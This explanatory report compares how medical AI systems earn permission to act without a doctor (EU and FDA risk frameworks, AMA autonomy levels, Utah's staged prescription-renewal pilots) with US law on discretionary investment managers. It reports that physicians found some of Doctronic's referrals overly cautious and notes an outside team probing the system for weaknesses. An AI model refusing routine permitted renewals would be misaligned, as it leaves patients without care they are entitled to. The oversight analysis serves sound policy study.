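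Rule 11 does not exempt software just because a doctor can check its advice. The chemotherapy-ranking software that is exempt from device regulation in the United States would probably fall into one of Europe's top two classes, because a bad choice of cancer drug can kill. IDx-DR is harder to classify. A missed case can end in blindness, which is irreversible and suggests class III, but the disease progresses slowly and patients are retested every year, which suggests a lower class.

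Rule 22 places in class III any device that delivers treatment and contains a diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. Its examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. Europe thus treats the closed loop itself as a reason for the strictest class, whereas the FDA decided that special controls were enough for class II. Such systems can still be approved in Europe. CamAPS Liberty, an insulin controller that needs no input at meals, received European approval in January 2026, according to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*.

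The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, proposed another way to rank software in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). Its grid combines the purpose of the software's output with the seriousness of the patient's condition. Category IV has the greatest potential impact on health:

| Purpose of the output | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
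|---|---|---|---|
| Informs a decision about care | I | I | II |
| Drives that decision | I | II | III |
| Diagnoses or treats | II | III | IV |

Software "informs" when it gives clinicians treatment options or gathers relevant data for them. It "drives" when it identifies early signs of a disease or helps a clinician reach a diagnosis or use a treatment safely, as JD Supra explains. A third device is useful for comparison here. In March, the FDA (2026) moved software-aided devices for detecting melanoma from class III to class II. Trained physicians use these devices alongside their own examination of the skin. A plausible placement of the three devices, though not an official one, is this:

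| Device | Purpose of output | Condition | Grid category | FDA class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin controller | Treat | Critical | IV | II |
| IDx-DR | Diagnose | Serious | III | II |
| Melanoma detection aid | Drive | Critical | III | II |

IDx-DR could also go in category II, because "identifying early signs of a disease" describes it fairly well. The larger problem is that the grid ranks software by how important its information is and doesn't distinguish advice from execution. An app that tells a patient to inject six units of insulin and a controller that delivers six units by itself could both be in category IV.

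The European Commission proposed changes to the device rules in December 2025, partly to bring Rule 11 closer to this grid. According to RAPS, Commission official Al Khayat said the aim was to avoid putting software in a high class when it had little effect on patients, but that it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words". The industry association COCIR objects in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that the terms "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are still too open to interpretation. Lawyers writing in Solicitors Journal (*EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*) think the change is modest and that almost all device software would stay in class IIa or above.

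The proposal is not yet law. In June, EU governments broadly supported it but had not yet agreed on a common position, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). The European Parliament's health committee has since adopted its position, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported. The full Parliament plans to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

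### What happens if the doctor does nothing

A medical billing system comes closer to distinguishing advice from execution. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes the CPT codes that US doctors use to report their services to insurers. Since 2021 its coding panel has used a taxonomy to classify services that involve AI, and it revised the definitions in May 2026. The panel has accepted 43 codes classified this way, in fields including cardiology, eye care and insulin dosing, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

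Under the current definitions in AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, assistive software provides relevant data without calculating a score or drawing a conclusion, and a clinician has to interpret it. Augmentative software produces something new from the data, such as a risk score, but not an independent conclusion. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a clinician's involvement at the time. It has three levels:

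- At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician must decide whether to carry it out.
- At Level II, the software gives a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens, for example by sending an alert.
- At Level III, the software starts treatment automatically and continues unless a clinician intervenes.

A busy doctor who ignores Level I software may delay care because nothing happens until the doctor acts, whereas Level III software continues treatment even if the doctor ignores it. The AMA expects doctors to supervise Level III software by reviewing its performance, typically over several interventions, so they would judge whether treatment is meeting its goals rather than approve each dose.

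The AMA's older definitions drew this line less clearly. In AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), Level II software offered a chance to override its decision but "may require" a clinician's action to implement it, so the same software could wait for permission or proceed without it. The new wording describes an "impending action" that a clinician can stop, which fits a system that proceeds by default.

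The AMA lists retinal imaging as an example of an autonomous service. IDx-DR fits the AMA's Level I because a clinician has to make the referral. An insulin controller looks like Level III, but the patient is the person best placed to intervene overnight, and the doctor may review the data weeks later. The AMA's levels describe services for billing and don't impose safety requirements, so a Level III label doesn't show whether the software is good enough to act alone.

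### Why this is hard to repeat for a general system

Regulators have allowed autonomy where the task is narrow, its success is measurable and the limits are known. IDx-DR answers one question about one disease, and the trial could compare each answer with an expert grade. An insulin controller adjusts one drug to keep one measurement near a target. Both also have a safe fallback. If IDx-DR can't give a result, the patient goes to a specialist, and if the insulin controller can't do its job, the pump can return to a preset schedule.

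A general medical assistant would need evidence on hundreds of conditions, many of them much rarer than retinopathy. In the IDx-DR trial, 198 participants, about a quarter, had the disease, partly because the company recruited high-risk patients. For a condition that affects 1 patient in 100, a trial would need about 19,800 participants to include as many cases, unless it also recruited selectively, and it would still measure performance on only that condition. For many questions, such as whether an elderly patient should stop taking one of eight drugs, experts may not agree on a right answer to compare with the software's.

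A general model's inputs are also harder to control. IDx-DR can reject a blurred photograph, but a patient's typed description of chest pain may be legible and still leave out the most important symptom. An insulin controller can use only cleared sensors and pumps, whereas a general agent needs access to many tools that nobody tested together to be useful. IDx locked its software before the trial so that the results would apply to the product it sold. An update meant to improve a general model on one task may change its performance on thousands of others.

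An insulin controller also gets feedback on its errors, so it can adjust when later glucose readings show that a dose was slightly wrong. A general assistant that wrongly tells someone a lump is harmless gets no such reading, and the patient may not return for months.

A regulator could still authorize a general system one function at a time, much as insulin controllers gained permission for new groups of patients. The maker could then switch off autonomous action for any function that lacks its own evidence. This approach would suit common, repetitive tasks such as renewing a stable prescription, but it would not help with unusual requests, which are much of the reason for using a general system.

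## How a medical AI system earns permission to act without a doctor

No single trial can cover everything a general medical assistant might do, so US regulators are looking for ways to give such systems more independence in stages. The FDA has published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Utah is already running pilots with real patients, the first of which uses an AI system to renew prescriptions. Doctors first check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then check renewals afterwards, and eventually check only a sample.

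### What the FDA is considering

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* came out on August 18, 2026, and the comment period closed on October 19. It is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. The FDA says the paper proposes no change in policy and does not tell companies what evidence to submit. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes.

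The FDA discussion paper's risk framework has two axes. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the first axis, what the software does, runs from giving information that points to no particular action, to giving information that directs one, to acting under supervision, to acting by itself. The second axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that explains what a cholesterol test measures would probably be low on both axes, and an agent that stops a heart patient's blood thinner would be high on both.

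The FDA's first axis fits AI agents better than the international risk grid does because it separates advice from execution. How well it works would depend largely on whether the FDA accepts nominal review as supervision.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, notes that the FDA's framework doesn't help developers determine whether their software is a device. That matters to companies such as Dexcom, which added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and, according to MedTech Dive, said the feature needed no FDA submission. Covington also notes that the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the framework would require or how the framework relates to the three existing device classes.

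Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that software patients use directly may need stronger controls because patients are less likely to recognize a mistake. The exemption for clinical advice software follows similar reasoning.

### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA doubts a trial like IDx-DR's would suit generative AI. Digital Health Insights quotes the agency's concern that methods designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate for such systems.

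The alternative it describes is a competency assessment, loosely based on how physicians train and qualify. The FDA would expect benchmark tests outside the clinic, then clinical confirmation that the device performs as intended. Many of these devices will run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company built. The FDA would evaluate the finished product that users see, not the foundation model alone, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The agency also cites two studies that propose copying more of a doctor's career, including licensing exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation.

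Medical exams, like tests of AI systems, cover only a small sample of what comes up in practice. Examiners can rely on that sample partly because people who answer hard questions about kidney disease can nearly always do easier things, such as noticing that a patient has misunderstood a question. A language model may pass the hard test and fail the easy one, so its good score is weaker evidence than a doctor's about anything the test left out. Unlike a doctor, a foundation model can also change overnight, because its developer can update it for every product that uses it.

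The FDA therefore asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* notes that monitoring after release may have to cover the foundation model as well as the maker's own software. Foundation model developers could also voluntarily file information about their models with the FDA, and device makers could cite that information with permission.

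According to Covington, the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This could let useful products reach patients sooner, but it would expose some patients to errors that a longer trial would have found, and the FDA would have to be able to act quickly on what monitoring revealed. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* says the ideas for controls before release fit existing processes, while those for controls afterwards may need new authority. The FDA may therefore lack some of the powers this trade would depend on.

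The FDA recognizes that AI agents, which can plan several steps and use outside tools, may bring their own risks, and that only some of them will be medical devices. It asks whether agents need extra evaluation and oversight but proposes no separate framework for them.

Companies may wait a long time for answers. According to Covington, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy by deciding individual cases.

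An artificial doctor also raises the question of who would license it, since the FDA authorizes products while states license physicians. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, includes one possible division of labor. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would then police the system's conduct. This is one of four long-term models Utah is considering, but the state's current pilots already look something like the residency.

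### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can exempt a company from state rules for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, signed an agreement in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions in January 2026, according to TechTarget. For this pilot, the state made exceptions to its laws on professional licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

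A state can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, made this point about a later pilot in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). She asked whether the software was a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot's legality in practice therefore depends partly on the FDA not intervening, which could change even if nothing changes in Utah.

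The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how software can renew a prescription. Patients prove their identity and photograph a pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software checks Surescripts' records of dispensed prescriptions for a newer dose or schedule. It asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

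The original list had about 190 drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants and birth control. It excluded controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list also excluded drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memo calls for blood test results on file before the software renews several listed drugs, including the blood thinner apixaban.

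Under the agreement, doctors' involvement decreases in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The first phase is per-action approval and the other two are a standing mandate, as those terms were used for the household's agent. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no passing mark.

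The state later made it harder to leave the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval to advance. This is an improvement because under the old rule, 250 prescriptions spread over about 190 drugs would have averaged little more than one per drug, and the physicians might have seen hardly any for the riskiest drugs.

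The software must pass a case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, even when no physician has looked at it. The state says this physician is accountable and that licensing standards still apply. But in the original agreement, the licensing division promised not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against physicians merely for being the named prescriber, as long as they did not deal directly with the patient. A patient could still sue, but this promise removes one of the main reasons for the physician to act as a safeguard.

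The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. Doctronic had stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. It now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

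### The first results

In May 2026, while the pilot was still in phase one, Utah published results from its first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

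For every 100 requests, the software recommended about 72 renewals. The first physician accepted about 66 of them, the second accepted another 4, and neither accepted the remaining 2. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only renewals that the first physician had not accepted. Utah requires at least 95% agreement in its newer pilots for starting treatment. Doctronic would meet that standard only if the second physician's approvals were counted.

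In the other 28% of cases, the software referred the patient to a physician instead of renewing the prescription. Physicians agreed with 69% of these decisions and considered the rest too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would be convenient for patients, but the earlier reviews would then be of a more cautious system than the one in use.

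State officials found the results encouraging. In slides for the medical board, they reported that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, and that an outside evaluation had begun. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot was helping patients.

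The physicians judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered, which weakens all these agreement figures. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the software and the reviewer could both approve the drug, and the case would count as agreement. The state acknowledges in its memo that a dispensing record lacks laboratory results and recent diagnoses, and that these matter most in long-term illness, the kind the pilot covers.

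The state still decided against requiring full medical records. It argued that pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy clinics often renew prescriptions without them, and that a strict rule would exclude many of the patients who most need the service. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and that it record the reasons of those who refuse. The state's argument about access is reasonable, but it doesn't make the agreement rate better evidence of safety.

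### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They were concerned that the AI would authorize refills without the necessary clinical oversight. According to Fierce Healthcare, the board also said it had learned of the arrangement only after the system was live.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had examined the plan beforehand, a physician was still reviewing every refill, and the state could cancel the pilot at any time. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory. Physician review was a good reason not to stop phase one immediately, but it did not answer the objection to the later phases, whose purpose is to remove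 that review.

The American College of Physicians opposed letting AI approve prescription renewals without a physician's review at the time of approval. It argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication, so a renewal that looks routine may not be.

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had been "very conservative" in choosing drugs and hoped to add more once the system had proved safe. Meanwhile, the state shortened the list by removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, which is used in headache medicines. Its May memo also proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a physician after about 90 days. Any worrying answer would go to a physician. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

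### Starting a treatment

In October, Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health will prescribe acne treatments to patients who have not had them before. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, calls the state's program controversial and notes that the new pilots could eventually provide care without human review.

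Nolla's is the bigger step, because its software has to assess the patient's condition as well as check that an earlier decision still makes sense. But the state limits it to choosing from approved creams and gels, based on photographs of the face and answers to structured questions. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

| | Check before release | Check after release | Later checks |
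|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original agreement | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients, every renewal | 5–10% each month |
| Nolla, according to ASCO AI in Oncology | 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | A sample each week |

The state's own description differs somewhat: two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, a company needs at least 95% agreement and no case in which the software missed a mandatory reason to stop. After a severe adverse event, the system must go back to full physician review. Doctronic's original agreement has no such automatic return, though the state can cancel the agreement at any time.

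Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. That leaves up to 4 disagreements in every 100 cases, which could range from a preference for another cream to a missed pregnancy.

### How much a clean record can prove

Physicians who review a few hundred ordinary cases would quickly notice a common problem, such as the software misreading one pill bottle in 20. But they could easily miss rare problems, and with low-risk drugs most of the serious harm is likely to be rare.

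Suppose physicians review *n* renewals and find no harmful errors. If each renewal has a chance *p* of containing such an error, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest error rate compatible with that record is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

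| Cases reviewed without a harmful error | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 250 | 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even if reviewers found no harmful errors in the first phase's 250 reviews, Doctronic's software could still make one in up to 1.2% of renewals. Knowledge of the drugs may make such a high rate implausible, but that reassurance comes from the choice of drugs, not from the reviews. The 1.2% limit also assumes that reviewers catch every error and that the software and its patients stay the same. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the limit doubles to 2.4%, and if the company tunes the system or adds drugs, the second assumption fails.

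Monitoring a sample takes even longer to reveal rare harm. Suppose 1 in 10,000 renewals contains a harmful error and physicians check 10% of renewals. Over 300,000 renewals, about 30 harmful errors would occur, and physicians would have the chance to catch about 3 of them.

Regulators can learn more from the same number of reviews by concentrating on dangerous cases. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 involves a dangerous drug combination. If the developer tests the software on 300 varied, simulated requests of this kind and it stops all of them, its failure rate on such requests is probably below 1%. The rate of harm from this cause is then below 1 in 100,000 requests. Establishing the same limit from ordinary cases would take about 300,000 reviews with no such harm. The FDA's benchmark tests could include these simulated requests before any patient is involved. But simulated patients may be more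 forthcoming than real ones, and the method covers only dangers that someone has thought of.

Nolla's requirement of no missed stops is a stronger test when more patients have a condition that should stop the software. If only 5 of the first 100 patients had such a condition, a perfect record on those 5 would be compatible with missing up to 45% of such patients in the long run.

To find dangers that nobody anticipated, the state would need to track what happens to patients, such as whether they go to the hospital in the following months. It would also need to compare them with similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way, because doctors make mistakes too and some people become ill when they can't get a refill. Doctronic has to report any adverse outcome it becomes aware of, but none of the benchmarks in its agreement includes this comparison. Every medication group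 also needs the same 250 prescriptions, even though wrongly renewing a blood thinner can do far more harm than wrongly renewing an allergy pill.

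## How American law separates investment advisers from discretionary managers

Utah lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions, at first with a doctor's approval and later without it. Investors have long had a similar choice. They can hire someone to recommend trades and wait for approval, or give someone discretion, the authority to trade without asking.

The distinction between advisers and discretionary managers overlaps with US law's distinction between brokers and investment advisers. A broker carries out trades for customers, usually for a commission, and often gives advice along the way. An investment adviser charges for the advice itself. Either may have discretion, and an adviser who has it is a discretionary manager. A broker with broad discretion becomes subject to a different statute and takes on a continuing duty to look after the account. An adviser already owes a fiduciary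 duty, so discretion mostly adds tasks. In a pension plan, discretion can move liability from one party to another.

### What counts as discretion

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs brokers and exchanges, defines investment discretion in section 3(a)(35). According to the text in the Federal Reserve's *Section 3—Definitions and Application*, a person exercises discretion over an account by doing any of these things, directly or indirectly:

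- having authority to determine what the account buys or sells (clause A)
- making those decisions even though someone else may have responsibility for them (clause B)
- otherwise influencing the account's trades in a way that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has decided, by rule, to cover (clause C).

Clause A covers a manager with a signed agreement, and clause B covers people who make the decisions without one. A client's signature on an order therefore doesn't settle who has discretion. If a retired man's nephew picks every trade and the man signs the orders without reading them, the nephew arguably has discretion over the account, even though the man is responsible for it.

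The definition applies only to a "person", which under the Act means a human being, a company or a government body. When software picks the trades, any discretion in this sense belongs to a person or company that exercises it through the software.

### Why broad discretion turns a broker into an adviser

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 regulates people who give advice about securities for pay. It excludes brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and who receive no special compensation for it. The SEC explained how discretion affects this exclusion in a 2019 Federal Register interpretation.

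Brokers were already giving a lot of advice in 1940, including company data, market letters, tax information and predictions from price charts. The SEC therefore treats a broker's advice as incidental if it is connected with, and reasonably related to, a primary business of carrying out trades, regardless of how much advice the broker gives or how important it is.

Unlimited discretion fails this test. The SEC defines it as the ability or authority to buy and sell for a customer without consulting them. A broker with that power continuously makes the trading decisions rather than helping the customer make them, so the relationship is mainly advisory and the exclusion no longer applies. The broker generally has to register as an investment adviser to keep such an account.

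A broker can still have temporary or limited discretion without becoming an adviser. The SEC gives these examples:

- choosing the price or time for a customer's order to trade a definite amount of a specified security
- trading on isolated occasions while the customer is unavailable for a limited period
- moving cash between money market funds or similar holdings
- trading to meet calls for collateral or other obligations that the customer has specified
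- selling securities at a loss for tax purposes and buying similar ones
- buying a bond with a specified credit rating and maturity
- trading a security, or type of security, within specific parameters set by the customer.

In most of these examples, the broker decides some part of a trade without the customer's approval. The SEC focuses on how much the customer has left open. A broker told to buy a ten-year bond with a certain credit rating chooses among close substitutes, but one told to invest for growth decides almost everything.

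The last example is the hardest to apply because the SEC doesn't explain how specific the parameters must be. It considers all the facts of the relationship instead. It also deleted an earlier statement that a broker could make decisions for an absent customer for up to a few months, because discretion lasting that long may show that the relationship is mainly advisory.

Several commenters on the SEC's proposals wanted any discretion, however brief, to bring a broker under the Advisers Act. That rule would be clearer, but the SEC acknowledges that when brokers limit their discretion, customers may get worse prices because the broker has to reach them before trading.

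The SEC treats monitoring similarly. A broker may agree to review an ordinary investor's account every quarter and recommend changes, but not to monitor it continuously. Each agreed review produces a recommendation to buy, sell or hold, which must meet Regulation Best Interest, the conduct standard the SEC adopted for brokers in 2019.

At the end of 2018, only 363 of about 3,764 registered brokerage firms were also registered with the SEC as investment advisers, but those firms held over 90 million of the industry's 140 million customer accounts. A customer of such a firm could have one account under the broker rules and another under the adviser rules.

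### What an adviser owes with and without discretion

An investment adviser is a fiduciary under federal law whether or not the client approves each trade. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides the fiduciary duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty.

The duty of care requires an adviser to give advice that is in the client's best interest. An adviser to an ordinary investor must ask about the person's finances, experience and goals, and must generally update that information after an important change, such as retirement or marriage. The adviser must also investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information.

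Under the duty of loyalty, advisers may not put their own interests ahead of the client's. They must eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. But a client's consent to a conflict doesn't excuse advice that is against the client's interest.

An adviser with discretion typically chooses the brokers who carry out the client's trades, and so must seek the most favorable total cost or proceeds under the circumstances. Discretion has less effect on the duty to monitor. An adviser who charges a regular fee based on the size of a portfolio has an extensive duty to monitor it, while one who writes a single financial plan for a one-time fee probably has none. The SEC quotes the legal scholar Arthur Laby, who points out that an adviser who has agreed to supervise an account continuously must do so even if the client makes every decision and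 no trading occurs. A broker has no duty to monitor an account in which the client makes every decision.

The claim that discretion brings heavier duties is therefore only roughly true. A manager who picks bonds for an investment fund may have full discretion within tight limits on credit quality, maturity and concentration. According to the SEC, an adviser who manages a family's portfolio with few restrictions has significantly different obligations. The family's adviser has to work out what the family needs, whereas the fund's contract already sets out most of what the bond manager should do.

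Clients and advisers can shape the service by agreement but can't waive the fiduciary duty altogether. Their contract may not state that the adviser isn't a fiduciary or waive every conflict of interest in advance. The SEC also sees few, if any, circumstances in which an adviser's contract with an ordinary client may properly suggest that the client has given up legal claims that can't be waived.

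The SEC explains why broad waivers are suspect by quoting the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law on people who act for others. A client who releases an agent in advance can't foresee all the ways the agent might take advantage, whereas a client who consents to a specific transaction has a "focused opportunity to assess risks" that are easier to identify. The same reasoning supports giving a client more protection under a standing mandate than under per-action approval, because the person who signs the mandate can't yet see the trades.

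### Replacing the customer's approval with the firm's

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by the SEC, regulates how brokers use the discretion they are allowed. Under FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, the customer must first authorize one or more named individuals in writing, and the firm must accept the account in writing. The firm, or someone it designates, must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing. The rule prohibits trades that are too large or too frequent for the customer's resources and the character of the account, and it requires frequent reviews of discretionary accounts to detect them.

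The rule doesn't apply when a customer orders a definite amount of a specified security and leaves only the price or timing to the broker. That permission normally expires at the end of the business day. If a customer says "buy 100 shares of Ford when the price looks good" on Monday morning, the broker would normally have only until the end of that day to choose when to buy.

For discretionary orders, a supervisor's approval replaces the customer's. The supervisor seems to approve an order after the broker has entered it, as physicians do with renewals in the second phase of Doctronic's pilot. Review at that stage is better at catching a pattern of bad trades than at preventing a single one. The supervisor's firm may also earn a commission on each trade, so this review is less independent than a customer's own.

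### How liability moves in a pension plan

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which covers most private workplace pension plans, ties liability to discretion more explicitly than securities law does.

Suppose a company's pension committee pays a consultant to recommend investments. The consultant is a fiduciary under section 3(21) of ERISA, which covers people who give investment advice for a fee. The committee members are fiduciaries too, and they make the final choice. If they accept a careless recommendation without looking into it, they and the consultant may both be liable for the loss.

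The committee can instead appoint an investment manager under section 3(38). The manager must have the power to manage, buy or sell plan assets, be a registered investment adviser, a bank or an insurance company, and acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary. Under section 405(d), the plan's trustees are then not liable for the manager's acts or omissions merely because they are trustees, and they do not have to manage those assets themselves. The appointment also largely relieves the committee of liability for the manager's individual choices.

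The committee must still select the manager carefully and check on it at reasonable intervals. The committee would ordinarily not be liable for one bad investment by the manager, but it might be liable if it had never looked at the manager's record or if it kept the manager after learning of repeated breaches. The appointment also does not protect a trustee who knowingly takes part in a breach or helps to conceal one.

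The committee can't obtain this protection by always accepting the consultant's advice. Liability shifts only when a qualified firm takes over the decision and accepts fiduciary responsibility in writing. Otherwise, anyone who delegates the decision remains liable, and the beneficiaries can still sue them.

### When the client only appears to decide

Churning is when a broker trades a customer's account excessively to generate commissions, and it can be securities fraud. To win a churning case, a customer has to show that the broker controlled the account. That is easy if the broker had formal discretion. If the customer approved each trade, the court has to work out who was really deciding.

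A federal district court in Michigan set out the possibilities in *Leib v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith* (1978). It first distinguished between a broker's duties in nondiscretionary accounts, where the customer chooses the trades, and in discretionary ones:

| | Customer chooses the trades | Broker has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Before a trade | Study the security, explain its risks, disclose any personal interest and get the customer's authorization | Follow the customer's needs and objectives, without needing authorization for each trade |
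| After a trade | No continuing duty to follow the market or pass on news | Keep up with the market, act to protect the customer and report completed trades |
| The overall pattern | No duty to steer the customer away from heavy trading | Explain the practical effect and risks of the pattern of trading |

The court then described a hybrid account, in which the customer formally approves the trades but the broker has taken actual control. The broker in such an account owes the same duties as one with formal discretion.

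The court explained that judges weigh several factors to decide whether a broker has taken control. They are more likely to find control if the customer is very young, old or naive about money, or has a close personal relationship with the broker. Many trades without the customer's prior approval also point to control. Frequent discussions between the broker and the customer usually suggest that the customer is still in charge.

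In December 1971, Sheldon Leib, an accountant, opened a brokerage account with a $30,000 inheritance and listed his goals as "growth" and "speculative". His broker, John Kulhavi, suggested nearly all the stocks. They typically spoke four or five times a day, and Kulhavi never traded without Leib's permission. By the time Leib closed the account in April 1973, he had bought almost $300,000 of securities, about ten times his deposit, and had almost nothing left. He had paid about $10,100 in commissions and interest, so his investments had to gain roughly a third of his original deposit for him to break even.

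Leib lost the case. The court found that he had made the trading decisions himself, because he understood the market, discussed each trade and read his statements. Kulhavi, his broker, therefore had no duty to tell him that his pattern of trading was almost too risky to be profitable, even though it earned commissions for Kulhavi's firm. Kulhavi would have had to explain this risk if he had controlled the account.

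The judge contrasted Leib with Mrs. Hecht, a 77-year-old widow who had won an earlier churning case. She too received a slip for each trade and monthly statements, and she spoke to her broker several times a week. But the court in her case found that she knew nothing about trading commodities and very little about securities. Her broker controlled the account despite this communication, so keeping customers informed doesn't put them in control if they can't use the information.

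### The ability to say no

In *Follansbee v. Davis, Skaggs & Co., Inc.* (1982), the Ninth Circuit made the customer's ability central to the test. Merrill Follansbee was a Presbyterian minister with an economics degree who had inherited about $145,000 in securities. He praised his broker, Chester Bjerke, to friends, but after heavy losses he sued for churning and won at trial.

The Ninth Circuit reversed the judgment. In its view, the central issue is whether the customer has enough intelligence and understanding to evaluate the broker's recommendations and reject an unsuitable one. A customer who usually follows the advice hasn't necessarily lost control, because people don't normally keep a broker whose judgment they distrust. Unlike Mrs. Hecht, Follansbee could evaluate the advice. He read company reports, kept meticulous records and sometimes rejected Bjerke's suggestions. He misstated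 his tax bracket to invest in a cattle-feeding venture against Bjerke's advice, and lost the $10,000 he put in.

The FDA's independent review test also depends on the ability to evaluate advice, but the FDA applies it to a product before sale, while a court looks at one customer after a loss. A court can therefore protect someone like Mrs. Hecht, who received the usual information but couldn't assess it.

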